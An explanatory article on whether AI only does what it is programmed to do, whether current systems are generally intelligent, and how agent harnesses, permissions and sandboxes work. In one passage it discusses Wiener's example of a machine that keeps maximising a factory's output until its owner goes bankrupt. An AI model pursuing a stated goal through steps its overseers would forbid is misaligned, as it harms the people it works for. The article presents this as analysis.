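# Limits on what AI systems can do on their own, and how fast those limits may move

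## Three separate claims, and how today's AI systems are made

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to computer systems that do tasks which usually require human intelligence, such as holding a conversation, translating a letter or writing software. Since the release of the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, public discussion has centred on systems built around a large language model, a neural network trained on enormous amounts of text. Almost a billion people now use general-purpose AI systems in daily life, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which over 100 independent experts wrote for policymakers. People disagree about how much these systems can do on their own and how long their present limits will last.

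A common sceptical view is roughly that AI does only what its programming permits, that it has no general intelligence, and that this will not change soon. Published versions tend to make only some of these claims. The reference publisher EBSCO describes the tasks of present-day AI as ones that "must be programmed to function correctly", and treats general machine intelligence as unrealised. Chatham House (2023), a London policy institute, wrote that AI systems had imitated only narrow facets of human intelligence and could remain ineffective for some applications for many years. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, declared that the world was "in the singularity", the point at which machines surpass human intelligence and begin to improve themselves. Riemer and Peter (July 2026) replied in *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI* that the machines "are doing exactly what we built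 them to do", that humans and machines are not climbing one ladder of intelligence, and that a model gets smarter only through a new training run that people start. They also grant that the systems are getting better, which shows that someone can easily hold one part of the sceptical view more firmly than another.

The *programming claim* is that AI does only what its programming permits. The *narrowness claim* is that AI lacks general intelligence. People usually express this by saying that nobody has yet built artificial general intelligence (AGI). Definitions of AGI differ, but here it means AI that matches people across a wide range of mental tasks. The *persistence claim* is that AI will keep its present limits for some time.

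None of these claims follows from another. For example, the programming claim could be true while the narrowness claim is false. In 1955, in the grant proposal that gave AI its name, John McCarthy and three colleagues conjectured that every feature of intelligence could be described so precisely that a machine could simulate it. If they were right and somebody wrote the program, it would do only what its programming permits and would also be generally intelligent. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, quotes the conjecture and calls the assumption behind it unfounded, but the example works as long as the conjecture is coherent.

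IBM's chess computer Deep Blue is a case where the programming claim holds but the persistence claim fails. Garry Kasparov, then world champion, beat it in February 1996 and lost to an improved version in May 1997. Both versions followed instructions from IBM's engineers, but what those instructions made possible changed in fifteen months.

As for narrowness and persistence, the *International AI Safety Report* lists tasks that most experts agreed AI could not do, based on evidence published before December 2025. These include finishing multi-day projects independently and doing useful housework with a robot body. The same chapter presents four OECD scenarios for 2030, ranging from stagnation to accelerating progress. All four start from the same present limits, so a reader can fully accept the narrowness claim and still expect any of them.

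### From written rules to trained weights

Judging the programming claim requires knowing how a chatbot is programmed. A conventional program is a set of rules that people wrote. ELIZA, a chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum published in 1966, is a simple example. Bender explains that some of its rules swapped "I" and "you" and added a stock phrase, so the input "You hate me" produced "What makes you think I hate you?". Other rules looked for a keyword. If the user's sentence contained "everybody", the program could print a ready-made question about whom in particular the user had in mind. Weizenbaum could trace anything ELIZA printed to the rule that produced it.

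Nobody writes such rules for a language model, which is a neural network made of layers of simple units. Each unit combines numbers from the previous layer and passes on the result. Every connection between units has a strength, called a weight, and a large model has billions of weights. They determine how the model responds to any input. People design the network and the training procedure, which then sets the weights.

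The first stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with its own number. At every position, the network assigns a probability to each token that could come next. The training software then calculates a penalty, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is about 2.3 at a probability of 10% and about 0.7 at 50%. The software adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty, then moves on to the next batch of text. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, pretraining uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Patterns that improve the predictions build up in the weights without programmers entering rules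 of grammar or facts such as the capital of France.

Pretraining produces a model that continues text but is not yet a useful assistant, so developers train it further. They may show it worked examples of the behaviour they want. They also use reinforcement learning, in which software scores the model's attempts and makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. The scores can come from human preferences or, where a task has a checkable result, such as a sum or a piece of code, from an automatic test. Most of developers' earlier gains came from making models bigger, but since early 2025 a growing share has come from this later training and from letting models write long chains of reasoning before they answer.

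Once training ends, the developer freezes the weights. As Riemer and Peter stress, a model in use does not learn from its conversations, and improving its weights takes another round of training. Ordinary code, like ELIZA's, loads the weights, does the arithmetic and turns the resulting tokens back into text. More ordinary code turns the model into a product. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that connects several models to a chat window, web access and software that processes content. So "its programming" may refer to the code, the weights or both.

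The sceptics and the *International AI Safety Report* largely agree on this mechanism but describe the result differently. The report describes it in terms of learned internal representations and reasoning. Bender holds that a language model reproduces the distribution of word forms in text, and that testers who find "reasoning" in it may be misreading what the system does.

Much of the public has a different picture altogether. In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research polled 2,301 American adults, weighted to represent the country, with a margin of error of 3.2 percentage points. *How do people think AI works?* (2026), an independent analysis of the published data, gives the answers to two questions that bear on the programming claim. One asked what an AI system is actually doing when it responds to a prompt:

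| Answer chosen | Share |
|---|---|
| Looking up the exact answer in a database | 45% |
| Guessing which words should come next, from learned patterns | 28% |
| Following a script of prewritten responses | 21% |
| A human in the background writes the answer | 6% |

Regular users did no better than the rest, with 27% choosing the next-word answer. When asked how AI systems learn to write, 39% of respondents answered that the AI had read huge amounts of text, 33% that programmers had written down rules for writing, and 23% that people had typed in answers to millions of questions. Respondents picked from set options and 42% had never used a chatbot, so some of these answers will be guesses. Even so, about a third of American adults chose the written-rules answer, which describes ELIZA but not a language model.

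### One request through an agent

The simplest kind of chatbot produces one reply and stops. An agent is a model that software runs in a loop with tools, so it can take many steps towards a goal. The software that supplies the model's tools, memory and instructions is called the harness (or scaffolding). In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) describes the harness he works on at OpenAI for Codex, a programming agent, and follows a single request through it.

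The user types an instruction to add an architecture diagram to README.md, the file that introduces a software project to newcomers. The harness adds this instruction to the end of a much longer text, the prompt, which also contains general instructions, a list of tools (one of them runs commands on the user's computer), rules for which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask for approval, and the folder it is working in. The harness then sends the prompt to the model, which generates tokens one after another.

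In Bolin's example, the model first outputs a short passage of reasoning followed by a tool call, which is text in a fixed format that names a command. This command prints the contents of README.md. The model cannot open the file itself, so the harness runs the command, appends the file's contents to the prompt and puts the whole text through the model again. The model can then output another call, such as one that writes the diagram into the file, and the harness runs that too. The loop ends when the model outputs a message to the user with no more tool calls, in this case a message that a diagram explaining the client/server architecture is in place. If the user then complains that the diagram lacks something, the harness appends the complaint to all the earlier text and the loop starts again.

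One request can involve hundreds of these rounds, and the weights don't change during them. Only the text of the prompt and any changes the agent has made to files carry over from one round to the next. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so the harness replaces the record with a compressed version when it grows too long.

Riemer and Peter conclude from this design that an agent has no internal goal and that the harness has to supply the goal from outside the model on every cycle. Their conclusion matches Bolin's description of where the user's instruction is stored, but it leaves open what tendencies training has put into the weights. Those tendencies affect every cycle, whatever the prompt contains.

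### Skill, permission and the choice of goals

People often call agents autonomous, in at least three senses of the word. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an agent as an AI that plans, handles multi-step tasks and acts on its environment "with little to no human oversight". This definition combines what a system can do with how closely people watch it.

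Skill is the ability to get work done unaided. Researchers usually compare systems' skill with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The score depends on both the model and its harness, since the same weights can do more with better tools or a better record of earlier steps. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and tests, observes that most evaluations of agent autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, so they measure skill even when they are labeled "autonomy".

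Permission is how far people let a system act without them. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, treat it as a design decision and grade it by the user's role, from operator, who directs the work throughout, to observer, who can do little more than hit the emergency stop. A highly capable agent ranks low if it has to consult its user before each action, and a weak one can rank high if it runs unattended on a simple job. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, propose separate scales for the two at ExxonMobil and compare this to employment, where an employee may be fully able to do a task but still need approval first. In their scheme, an agent's capability limits the highest level of permission it can have, and the level it gets within that limit depends on the risk, who will answer for mistakes and whether an action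 can be undone. For example, a coding agent's changes to a code repository can usually be undone, but commands to an industrial chemical process cannot.

Some evidence suggests that what AI systems can do unaided differs from what users let them do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people use the company's coding agent, Claude Code. Among the longest sessions, the time the agent worked before stopping rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in three months. Because the rise was smooth across releases of new models, Anthropic infers that better models were not the only cause and that existing ones could already do more unaided than users let them. The inference is reasonable, but Anthropic was studying its own product and has a stake in the result, and the longest sessions may not resemble typical ones.

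Permission is set mostly in the harness, where people can read it. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* proposes scoring an agent's autonomy by inspecting the code that runs it, without running the agent. Codex is more complicated because part of its permission is a sandbox, a barrier that restricts what commands can reach, and part is a written instruction in the prompt about when to ask. The sandbox restricts commands whatever the model outputs, while the instruction depends on the model following it. Bolin adds that the sandbox covers Codex's own command tool but not tools from other suppliers, which have to enforce their own limits.

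Philosophers have generally used "autonomy" to mean the capacity to decide one's own goal or principle of action. Totschnig, in *Fully autonomous AI*, contrasts this with the usage of engineers, who call a machine autonomous if it operates without human guidance. For a long time, engineers achieved this by controlling the machine's surroundings, as with robots on an assembly line. Totschnig reports that most writers on the long-term future of AI deny that a machine could rationally choose its own final goal, because giving up its existing goal would be a mistake by the standard of that goal. He thinks this argument rests on questionable assumptions about what goals and values are. *Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence* (2025) places the two senses at opposite ends of a continuous range, with no sharp line between choosing means and choosing ends.

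The narrowness claim is about how widely a system's skill extends. Having to ask before every step does not make an agent less intelligent. The programming claim is about permission if it means that people set the limits on what a system does, and about the choice of goals if it means that a machine never originates its own goals. The persistence claim can apply to skill, permission or the choice of goals, which change at very different speeds. A Codex user can change the agent's permissions in the middle of a conversation, whereas a gain in skill takes a better harness or a newly trained model. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) points out that the field has no standard way of measuring how autonomous an agent is, so it is hard even to name a rate of change for the choice of goals.

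## The view that AI does only what its programming permits

The claim that a machine can do only what it is programmed to do is about a century older than the electronic computer. In 1843 Ada Lovelace published an English translation of an article on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished, and added her own notes. In Note G she warned readers against exaggerated ideas of the machine's powers. She wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" but could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". According to Mind Matters' *Lovelace*, she also speculated that the engine might compose music of any complexity. She thought the machine could do a great deal, provided people first knew how to order it.

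Modern defenders of this view often make Lovelace's sentence stricter. When the computer scientist Robert Marks quotes it in *Non-Computable You* (2022), he inserts the word "only" in brackets, so that the machine can do *only* whatever we know how to order. The context of her sentence gives some support for the insertion, but it turns a description of what machines can do into a limit on them. Marks then argues that surprising results are no evidence of creativity, and on his account AI is no more creative than a pencil. If a program searches through many possible solutions and returns one that nobody expected, he credits the programmer who chose which solutions to search.

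For language models, the best-known version comes from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues, who called such a model a "stochastic parrot". They meant a system that stitches words together according to how they tend to combine in its training text, without reference to meaning. In her 2026 article, Bender adds that developers infer abilities such as reasoning from scores on finite sets of test questions. She considers those inferences unsupported unless someone has a theory of how the system gets its above-chance scores. She also argues that the label "AI" makes separate, purpose-built systems look like one flexible learner.

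### Samuel's checkers program

Perhaps the most interesting defender is Arthur Samuel, an IBM engineer who wrote one of the first programs that learned. Samuel described it in July 1959. The program chose its moves in checkers by looking ahead, usually at least three moves counting both sides, and giving each resulting position a score. It then worked backwards, assuming that the opponent would always choose the reply that was worst for the machine, and played the move that came out best. The score was a weighted sum:

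score = piece advantage + c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + c₁₆x₁₆

Each x compares the two sides on some feature of the position. Each c is a weight whose size sets how much the feature counts and whose sign sets whether it counts for or against. Samuel supplied a list of 38 features, including some that he had found more or less by accident and that had nothing to do with usual checkers lore. The program used 16 at a time.

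Samuel left the program to work out the right weights and signs for itself. It compared the score it had given an earlier position with the score it calculated a little later by looking ahead. If the later score was higher, the earlier one had probably been too low, so the program gave more weight to the features that had counted in its favour. It moved features that kept proving unhelpful to the back of the reserve list and replaced them with others. For practice, the program played against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha changed its weights during a game while Beta kept its own fixed, and Beta took over Alpha's weights when Alpha did well enough.

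Samuel did not let the program change the piece-advantage term, which he regarded as one of the instructions that defined the task. He noted that if he reversed the term's sign, the program would play to lose its pieces and keep getting better at it.

In a first series of 28 games, the program's play improved from extremely poor to roughly that of a better-than-average player. By game 13 or 14 of a second series, the learning procedure had reversed the wrong signs that many features had started with. Samuel reported that a computer could learn in 8 or 10 hours of play to beat the person who wrote its program, and American Scientist's *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence* confirms that his program began beating him quite early. But it did not play at master level, and after 28 games it still couldn't win one standard ending with two kings against one. The University of Alberta's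 *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* judges that the program "never lived up to the billing" it received.

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener disputed the common belief that a machine can produce only what someone has put into it, which people often took to mean that a machine must always remain under human control. He argued that checkers programs showed originality, even in how they weighted their strategy, and were no longer fully under their makers' control. He granted that people might in principle come to understand any machine they build, but worried that they might understand it only after it had finished acting.

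Samuel answered in *Science* that September, and Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces passages from his reply. He wrote that a machine "is not a genie, it does not work by magic", and that, apart from rare malfunctions, nothing comes out of it that has not gone in. In his view, any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by rules the programmer specified. He argued that anyone who thinks otherwise must believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion.

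This is a strong version of the programming claim because Samuel knew exactly what a learning program could do. In his view, the weights that beat him resulted from instructions he had given. But he rejected the persistence claim and did not use the programming claim to predict that machines would stay weak. He concluded in his 1959 paper that learning schemes could greatly outperform an average person. Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, still called Wiener's fears largely unjustified, but he also faulted Wiener for assuming in 1952 that tasks that were hard for computers were impossible for them.

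### Turing's three replies

Alan Turing had already answered Lovelace in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). His replies are often run together, but they prove different things.

Turing first pointed out that machines frequently took him by surprise, mostly because he had calculated hastily or not at all. This disproves the idea that people who program a machine always know what it will do, but it doesn't prove that the machine originated anything. The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord, whom Mind Matters quotes, objects that such surprises arise because people are not smart or careful enough, or because the hardware fails. Turing foresaw a similar objection and replied that being surprised takes the same mental act whether the cause is a person, a book or a machine. That is true, but it doesn't show whether the machine originated anything. His better reply was to ask whether anyone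 can be certain that their own original work is more than the growth of what their teachers planted. If originating something means owing nothing to earlier inputs, people may not do it either.

In his second reply, Turing explains why surprises happen. He thought it a fallacy to assume that a mind sees all the consequences of a fact as soon as it is given the fact. The rules of checkers, for example, fit on a page and determine the result if both sides play perfectly. Samuel estimated that exploring every path through the game would take 10²¹ centuries. Nobody knew the result until 2007, when Jonathan Schaeffer's team at the University of Alberta proved, without exploring most of those paths, that perfect play ends in a draw. People can therefore learn something new from a machine that only carries out their instructions. Lovelace came close to this point herself in the longer passage that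 Bender quotes, where she expected that putting mathematical truths into a form the engine could use would give people new views of the theory.

Turing's third reply was that people could build a machine that learns. He proposed writing a program that resembled a child's mind and then educating it. The teacher would often know very little about what was going on inside, and Turing thought Lovelace's formula sounded strange when applied to such a machine. Samuel's program is an example. He knew how to order the computer to adjust its weights, but not what they should be. The developer of a language model is in the same position with billions of weights. So people can produce an ability that they do not know how to write down. In Turing's account, the machine still follows rules. The rules that govern learning stay fixed, and learning changes only less basic ones.

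### The Lovelace test

Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci tried to turn Lovelace's objection into an experiment in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test* (2001). In the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and tries to tell it from a person. The three researchers thought a machine could pass by using clever tricks. Their alternative, the Lovelace test, has three conditions. The machine must produce some output. It must do so through a process it can repeat, which rules out hardware flukes. And the machine's designer, or someone with the designer's knowledge and resources, must be unable to explain how the machine produced the output.

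Mind Matters reports that no machine has ever passed the test. The site belongs to a centre that promotes "human exceptionalism", but the larger problem is the word "explain". If describing the training procedure and tracing the arithmetic from input to output counts as an explanation, then anyone with the weights, the input and any random numbers used can in principle explain what a language model produces. No computer could then pass, even by producing a brilliant proof.

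The test might require an explanation, in terms a person can follow, of why the model produced one output and not another. Developers often cannot give one for a large neural network, so even dull outputs would pass. A machine that passed could also fail later, without having changed, because a researcher had worked out what it was doing. The test would therefore mostly measure what the designer knows. People would have trouble passing it too if neuroscientists learned to trace a thought fully through the brain.

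### Four meanings of the claim

Someone who says that AI does only what its programming permits could mean any of the following.

| Meaning | True by definition or open to test? | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The system executes its code | True by definition, apart from hardware faults | Nothing, since people would call any departure a fault |
| It does only what its designers foresaw | Open to test | A behaviour or ability that the designers did not predict |
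| It does only what they wanted or allowed | Open to test, if they state their wishes or rules beforehand | An action that they had forbidden or would have stopped |
| It produces nothing beyond its training data | Open to test only if "beyond" has a fixed meaning | A correct answer that copying and a stated kind of recombination could not supply |

Every program executes its code, from a pocket calculator's to any future program that outperforms people at everything, so this fact cannot show what AI is unable to do. To derive a limit from it, someone would have to show that intelligence has an essential part that no computation can produce. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, finds no generally accepted argument for this, except possibly in the case of conscious experience. He mentions Landgrebe and Smith, who argue that no known mathematical technique could produce such a part, but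 their arguments are not generally accepted.

The code that people write for a language model restricts the text it produces very little. The same code runs with weights that produce good French and with random weights that produce gibberish. If "programming" means this code, it permits almost any text. If "programming" also means the weights, it includes billions of numbers that no programmer chose.

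The usual argument starts from the fact that the system executes its code and concludes that it cannot do anything its makers did not foresee or want. This follows only if the makers know and approve of everything that results from their instructions. Turing's point about consequences shows that they may not know, and Wiener gave an example in which they would not approve. A machine programmed to maximize a bottle factory's production may keep producing until the unsold bottles bankrupt the owner. The machine needs no will of its own for this to happen, so Samuel's denial that machines have a will doesn't answer Wiener's worry. Samuel was right, though, that unforeseen behaviour is not evidence that a machine has a will.

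Whether a system does only what its designers foresaw depends on how precise the foresight has to be. Samuel did not foresee which signs his program would reverse, but he did foresee that it would adjust them, and he could be certain that it would play checkers and not chess. A defender of the view can therefore concede that designers don't foresee particular outputs and claim only that they foresee the kinds of things a system will do. This claim is more serious, and a good test would be for developers to write down what a new model will be able to do before they train it. Their surprise afterwards is weaker evidence, because people can be surprised by things they never tried to predict.

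"Permits" also has two senses: a program permits an action by making it possible, and a person by authorising it. If designers permit whatever they fail to prevent, the claim that a system does only what they permit is true even of accidents. If permitting means authorising, ordinary bugs refute the claim. During Samuel's second series of games, for example, a programming error disabled the procedure by which Beta took over Alpha's weights. The computer executed its instructions, but the result was not what Samuel wanted.

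The bottle factory is a harder case because its program contains no error of that sort. The machine pursues the stated goal, but the goal leaves out something the owner cares about. Samuel's "subsidiary intentions" include cases like this, where a step follows correctly from the goal the programmer specified but is one the programmer would have forbidden. Samuel's argument can't settle how often modern AI systems take such steps, or whether they do so against explicit instructions, because those are factual questions.

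If the claim about training data means that a model only copies, a single new sentence refutes it. Defenders usually mean that the model recombines what it has seen. But every English novel recombines familiar words, so they need to say in advance which recombinations would count as original. A reasonable test would use problems written after the developer had collected the training data, with answers that can be checked. Turing had a similar idea. As Rapaport notes, he compared his test to the oral examinations that show whether a student understands a subject or has "learnt it parrot fashion". Follow-up questions can reveal the difference because a student who has only memorised answers eventually runs out of them.

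Bender's warning about finite test sets is a good reason to be careful here, since a model may have seen very similar questions in training. But her description of a language model as a model of word forms mainly describes what pretraining rewards, and it leaves open which procedures the weights carry out. To predict the digits that follow a long multiplication, a model needs the answer, and there are far too many possible multiplications for it to have stored them all. It may have learned a method that works, or a rough one that often fails, and testing can show which. None of this shows that the model grasps meaning as people do, and the parrot argument could be right that it doesn't even if it solved every new problem it was given.

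Training data also does not have to come from people. Samuel did not give his program standard openings, and it learned largely from games against itself. Reinforcement learning likewise trains a model on its own attempts. Even if such a system never goes beyond its training data, it could still go beyond what people have written.

### Who answers for what the system does

Marks gives the programmer all the credit for what a search finds because the programmer chose what to search. This seems wrong as a rule about creativity. The inventors of checkers fixed the set of legal games, but nobody credits them with every clever win. Marks's reasoning is much more convincing when applied to responsibility, and this is the best argument left for defenders of the programming claim. People decide to build a system, choose what its training rewards, connect it to tools and switch it on. They remain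 answerable for what follows, even if the system does something none of them expected.

Responsibility for what a system does doesn't depend on predicting it, because people already answer for many things they can't predict in detail. In many legal systems, the keeper of a dangerous animal has to pay for the harm it does, even if the keeper didn't know whom it would bite or when. Even where the law asks whether harm was foreseeable, courts generally look at the kind of harm rather than the exact sequence of events. A company that releases a system knowing it sometimes behaves unexpectedly has chosen to take that risk.

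Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that people can fairly be held responsible only for what they control, and that the makers of learning machines no longer have enough control over what the machines do. This is a serious objection to blaming a programmer for a particular output. It has less force against holding people responsible for releasing the system, monitoring it closely enough and repairing the damage, since they control those things.

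In practice, it is harder to decide which people are responsible. Samuel wrote his program, set its goal and ran it. With a modern agent, one company may train the model, another may write the harness and a customer may supply the instruction, so several parties can contribute to an unwanted action. Wiener's point about speed also matters here, because if a machine acts faster than anyone can follow, the people responsible for it have to set its limits before they start it.

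## Whether current AI is generally intelligent: the cases for and against

People who agree about everything a current model can do may still disagree about whether it is generally intelligent, because they define the term differently. In September 2026, OpenAI suggested that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived, or was close, with its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, notes that AI met some older definitions of AGI several years ago but still lacks abilities that other definitions treat as essential.

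### Five definitions

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted a measure that would apply to any person, animal or machine. They started from the informal idea that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned it into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

π is the agent, which can be anything that receives observations and rewards and chooses actions. An environment μ, such as a game or a maze, is a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward, given everything that has happened so far. E is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and whose total reward is limited. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The weight 2^(−K(μ))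 halves with every extra bit, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 20.

Some weighting is necessary because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter chose this weighting to reward using Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, when an intelligence test includes the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected next number is 10, even though a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

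IBM's Deep Blue scores very low on this measure. It earns a high reward in chess, but chess is just one fairly complex environment with a small weight, and Deep Blue can do nothing in any other. Legg and Hutter rank it below a trivial program that keeps a table of which action has earned reward after each observation, because that program earns a little reward in almost every environment.

The formula's main drawback is that no program can calculate K(μ) for every environment. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) worked on a practical version and acknowledged that building a test from the definition is not straightforward. The weights also depend on the programming language used to describe the environments. If a change of language makes one description 10 bits longer, that environment's weight falls by a factor of 1,024. *A Decision Theoretic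 Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects the formula's appeal to Occam's razor. The formula also measures only degrees of intelligence and sets no score at which an agent becomes generally intelligent.

François Chollet, a computer scientist, thinks it is a mistake to measure performance alone, because enough practice can produce high skill without much intelligence. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) he defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks. His measure accounts for the system's priors (its built-in knowledge), its experience (its practice) and how far the new situations differ from that practice. Suppose two programs start with the same built-in knowledge and reach the same strength at chess, one after a thousand games and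 the other after a million. The one that needed a thousand games is more intelligent by his definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about the definition, endorses efficient learning as a sign of intelligence but expresses doubt that the everyday notion reduces to it.

How intelligent a language model is under Chollet's definition depends on whether its pretraining counts as experience or as a prior. If it counts as experience, the model has had far more practice than any person and learns very inefficiently. If it counts as a prior, comparable to what evolution built into the human brain, then a model that picks up a new task from three examples in its prompt is learning fast. Chollet wants general AI to start from roughly the same priors as people, which rules out treating most of the internet as built-in knowledge.

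Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI*, which Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues published in 2023, classifies AI systems by generality and performance instead of setting a single threshold for AGI. It separates narrow systems from general ones and grades performance on six levels. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) summarises these levels, which run from no AI to a superhuman level that outperforms everyone. In between, an "emerging" system does about as well as an unskilled person, and "competent", "expert" and "virtuoso" systems match at least the 50th, 90th and 99th percentile of skilled adults. Deep Blue is a virtuoso narrow system. DeepMind rated the ChatGPT of 2023 an emerging general system, so on this scheme a weak form of AGI already existed. In 2026 the company published *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, which sets out the aspects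 of human cognition that an AGI should match.

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This ties the term to a result that would matter to anyone with a job. But the work that counts can change, because a task may stop being economically valuable once machines do it almost for free. The charter also doesn't specify whether physical work counts. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in 2026 that he was "70 to 80% there" and spoke only of intellectual tasks that people do on a computer, according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*. In the same article, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, says AGI has been achieved, by which he means an agent that could create a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building a company like Nvidia at zero.

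*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that at least matches a well-educated adult in both the breadth of its mental abilities and its skill in each. The definition deliberately excludes economic value. The paper has more than 30 authors, including Gary Marcus, a leading critic of language models, as well as Yoshua Bengio and others who expect AI to become very powerful. Its list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists built over a century by analysing which test results correlate. The list has ten domains, each worth 10% of the total score, and a score of 100% means AGI.

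| Domain | What it includes | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Comprehension, composition, usage | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | New problems that habit cannot solve | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2% | 4% |
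| Long-term memory storage | Retaining what it has recently learned | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently, without inventing it | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images and video | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Many of the questions, such as what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete, are easy for people. Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, and testers decide by hand whether a system can do them. This makes it harder to train a model for the test, but the result depends more on the tester's judgement.

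Reading a total of 57% as a little over halfway to AGI assumes that strength in one domain can make up for weakness in another. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that an average can hide the complete absence of an ability. A system with nine perfect scores and no ability to retain anything new would score 90%. Multiplying the ten scores and taking the tenth root would avoid this, but GPT-4 and GPT-5 would then both score zero, despite the large improvement between them. The ten separate scores are more informative than either combined score.

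### Three of the definitions applied to Astra

| Definition | Verdict on GPT-6 Astra | Deciding point |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's levels | AGI, at least at the emerging level | It covers a wide range of non-physical tasks at least as well as ChatGPT did in 2023 |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Not AGI | It can score 90% at most if, like GPT-5, it gets zero for memory storage |
| OpenAI's charter | Not AGI if physical work counts, and otherwise unproven | It would have to outperform people at most valuable work, with little help |

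All three verdicts are compatible with the same facts about Astra. Ben Goertzel, who helped establish the term AGI and has been using the model, told Musser that it does nothing he couldn't do himself, but it works faster. That speed might count as outperforming him under OpenAI's charter, but it could help in only one of the ten domains in the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) compares families of AGI definitions. It says that people who claim AGI has arrived often use a well-educated adult as their standard, but that the systems Hendrycks and colleagues tested fail that standard because it requires parity across the whole range of abilities. It also points out that the 2025 definition doesn't state whether a system that performs only when prompted can qualify.

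### What current systems lack

A language model with frozen weights does not improve with experience the way a person does in the first weeks of a new job, and it loses whatever it picks up from a prompt once that text is gone. Researchers call the missing ability continual learning. Its absence explains the zero scores for long-term memory storage, and is probably the gap on which AI developers and their critics agree most.

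Developers could in principle keep training a model while people use it, but training on new material changes the weights that hold older abilities and can damage those abilities, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A model that changed every day would also need new safety tests every day, and developers would have to keep the information of its millions of users separate. Developers instead have the harness save notes to a file and add them to a later prompt, or fit a very long record into the prompt. Notes work well for facts, such as a client's preferred format, but much less well for skills that people can't easily write down. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that long prompts can hide a lack of memory and make a system look more general than it is.

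Current models' inability to learn from experience is not a limit in principle. Samuel's checkers program changed its weights as it played in the 1950s, but doing this in a large general model without harming what it has already learned is still unsolved. In May 2026, Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models, said the ability to learn from experience was missing, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*. In October, Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* still listed it among the unsolved problems.

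It is less clear that general intelligence requires lasting memory. After brain surgery in 1953, the patient Henry Molaison could form almost no new memories of facts or events, yet his IQ was above average and nobody concluded that he had lost his general intelligence. David Duffy, in a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, compares language models to people with such neurological deficits. The comparison weakens the argument that a system without memory can't be intelligent, but it doesn't support the claim that a model can replace an employee, since Molaison could not have held most jobs.

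Another weakness is the amount of data that models need. In Hindustan Times' *Artificial Generative Intelligence may be on horizon in 5-10 years*, Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, calls the brain "sample-efficient" because it doesn't have to take in the whole internet to understand things. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would read far less than people do and learn much better from it. Current models clearly still need far more data than people do in pretraining. After pretraining, they can often pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt, so how far they lag behind people depends on whether one counts pretraining as experience. No known principle requires machines to use this much data, and the human brain shows that learning from less is physically possible.

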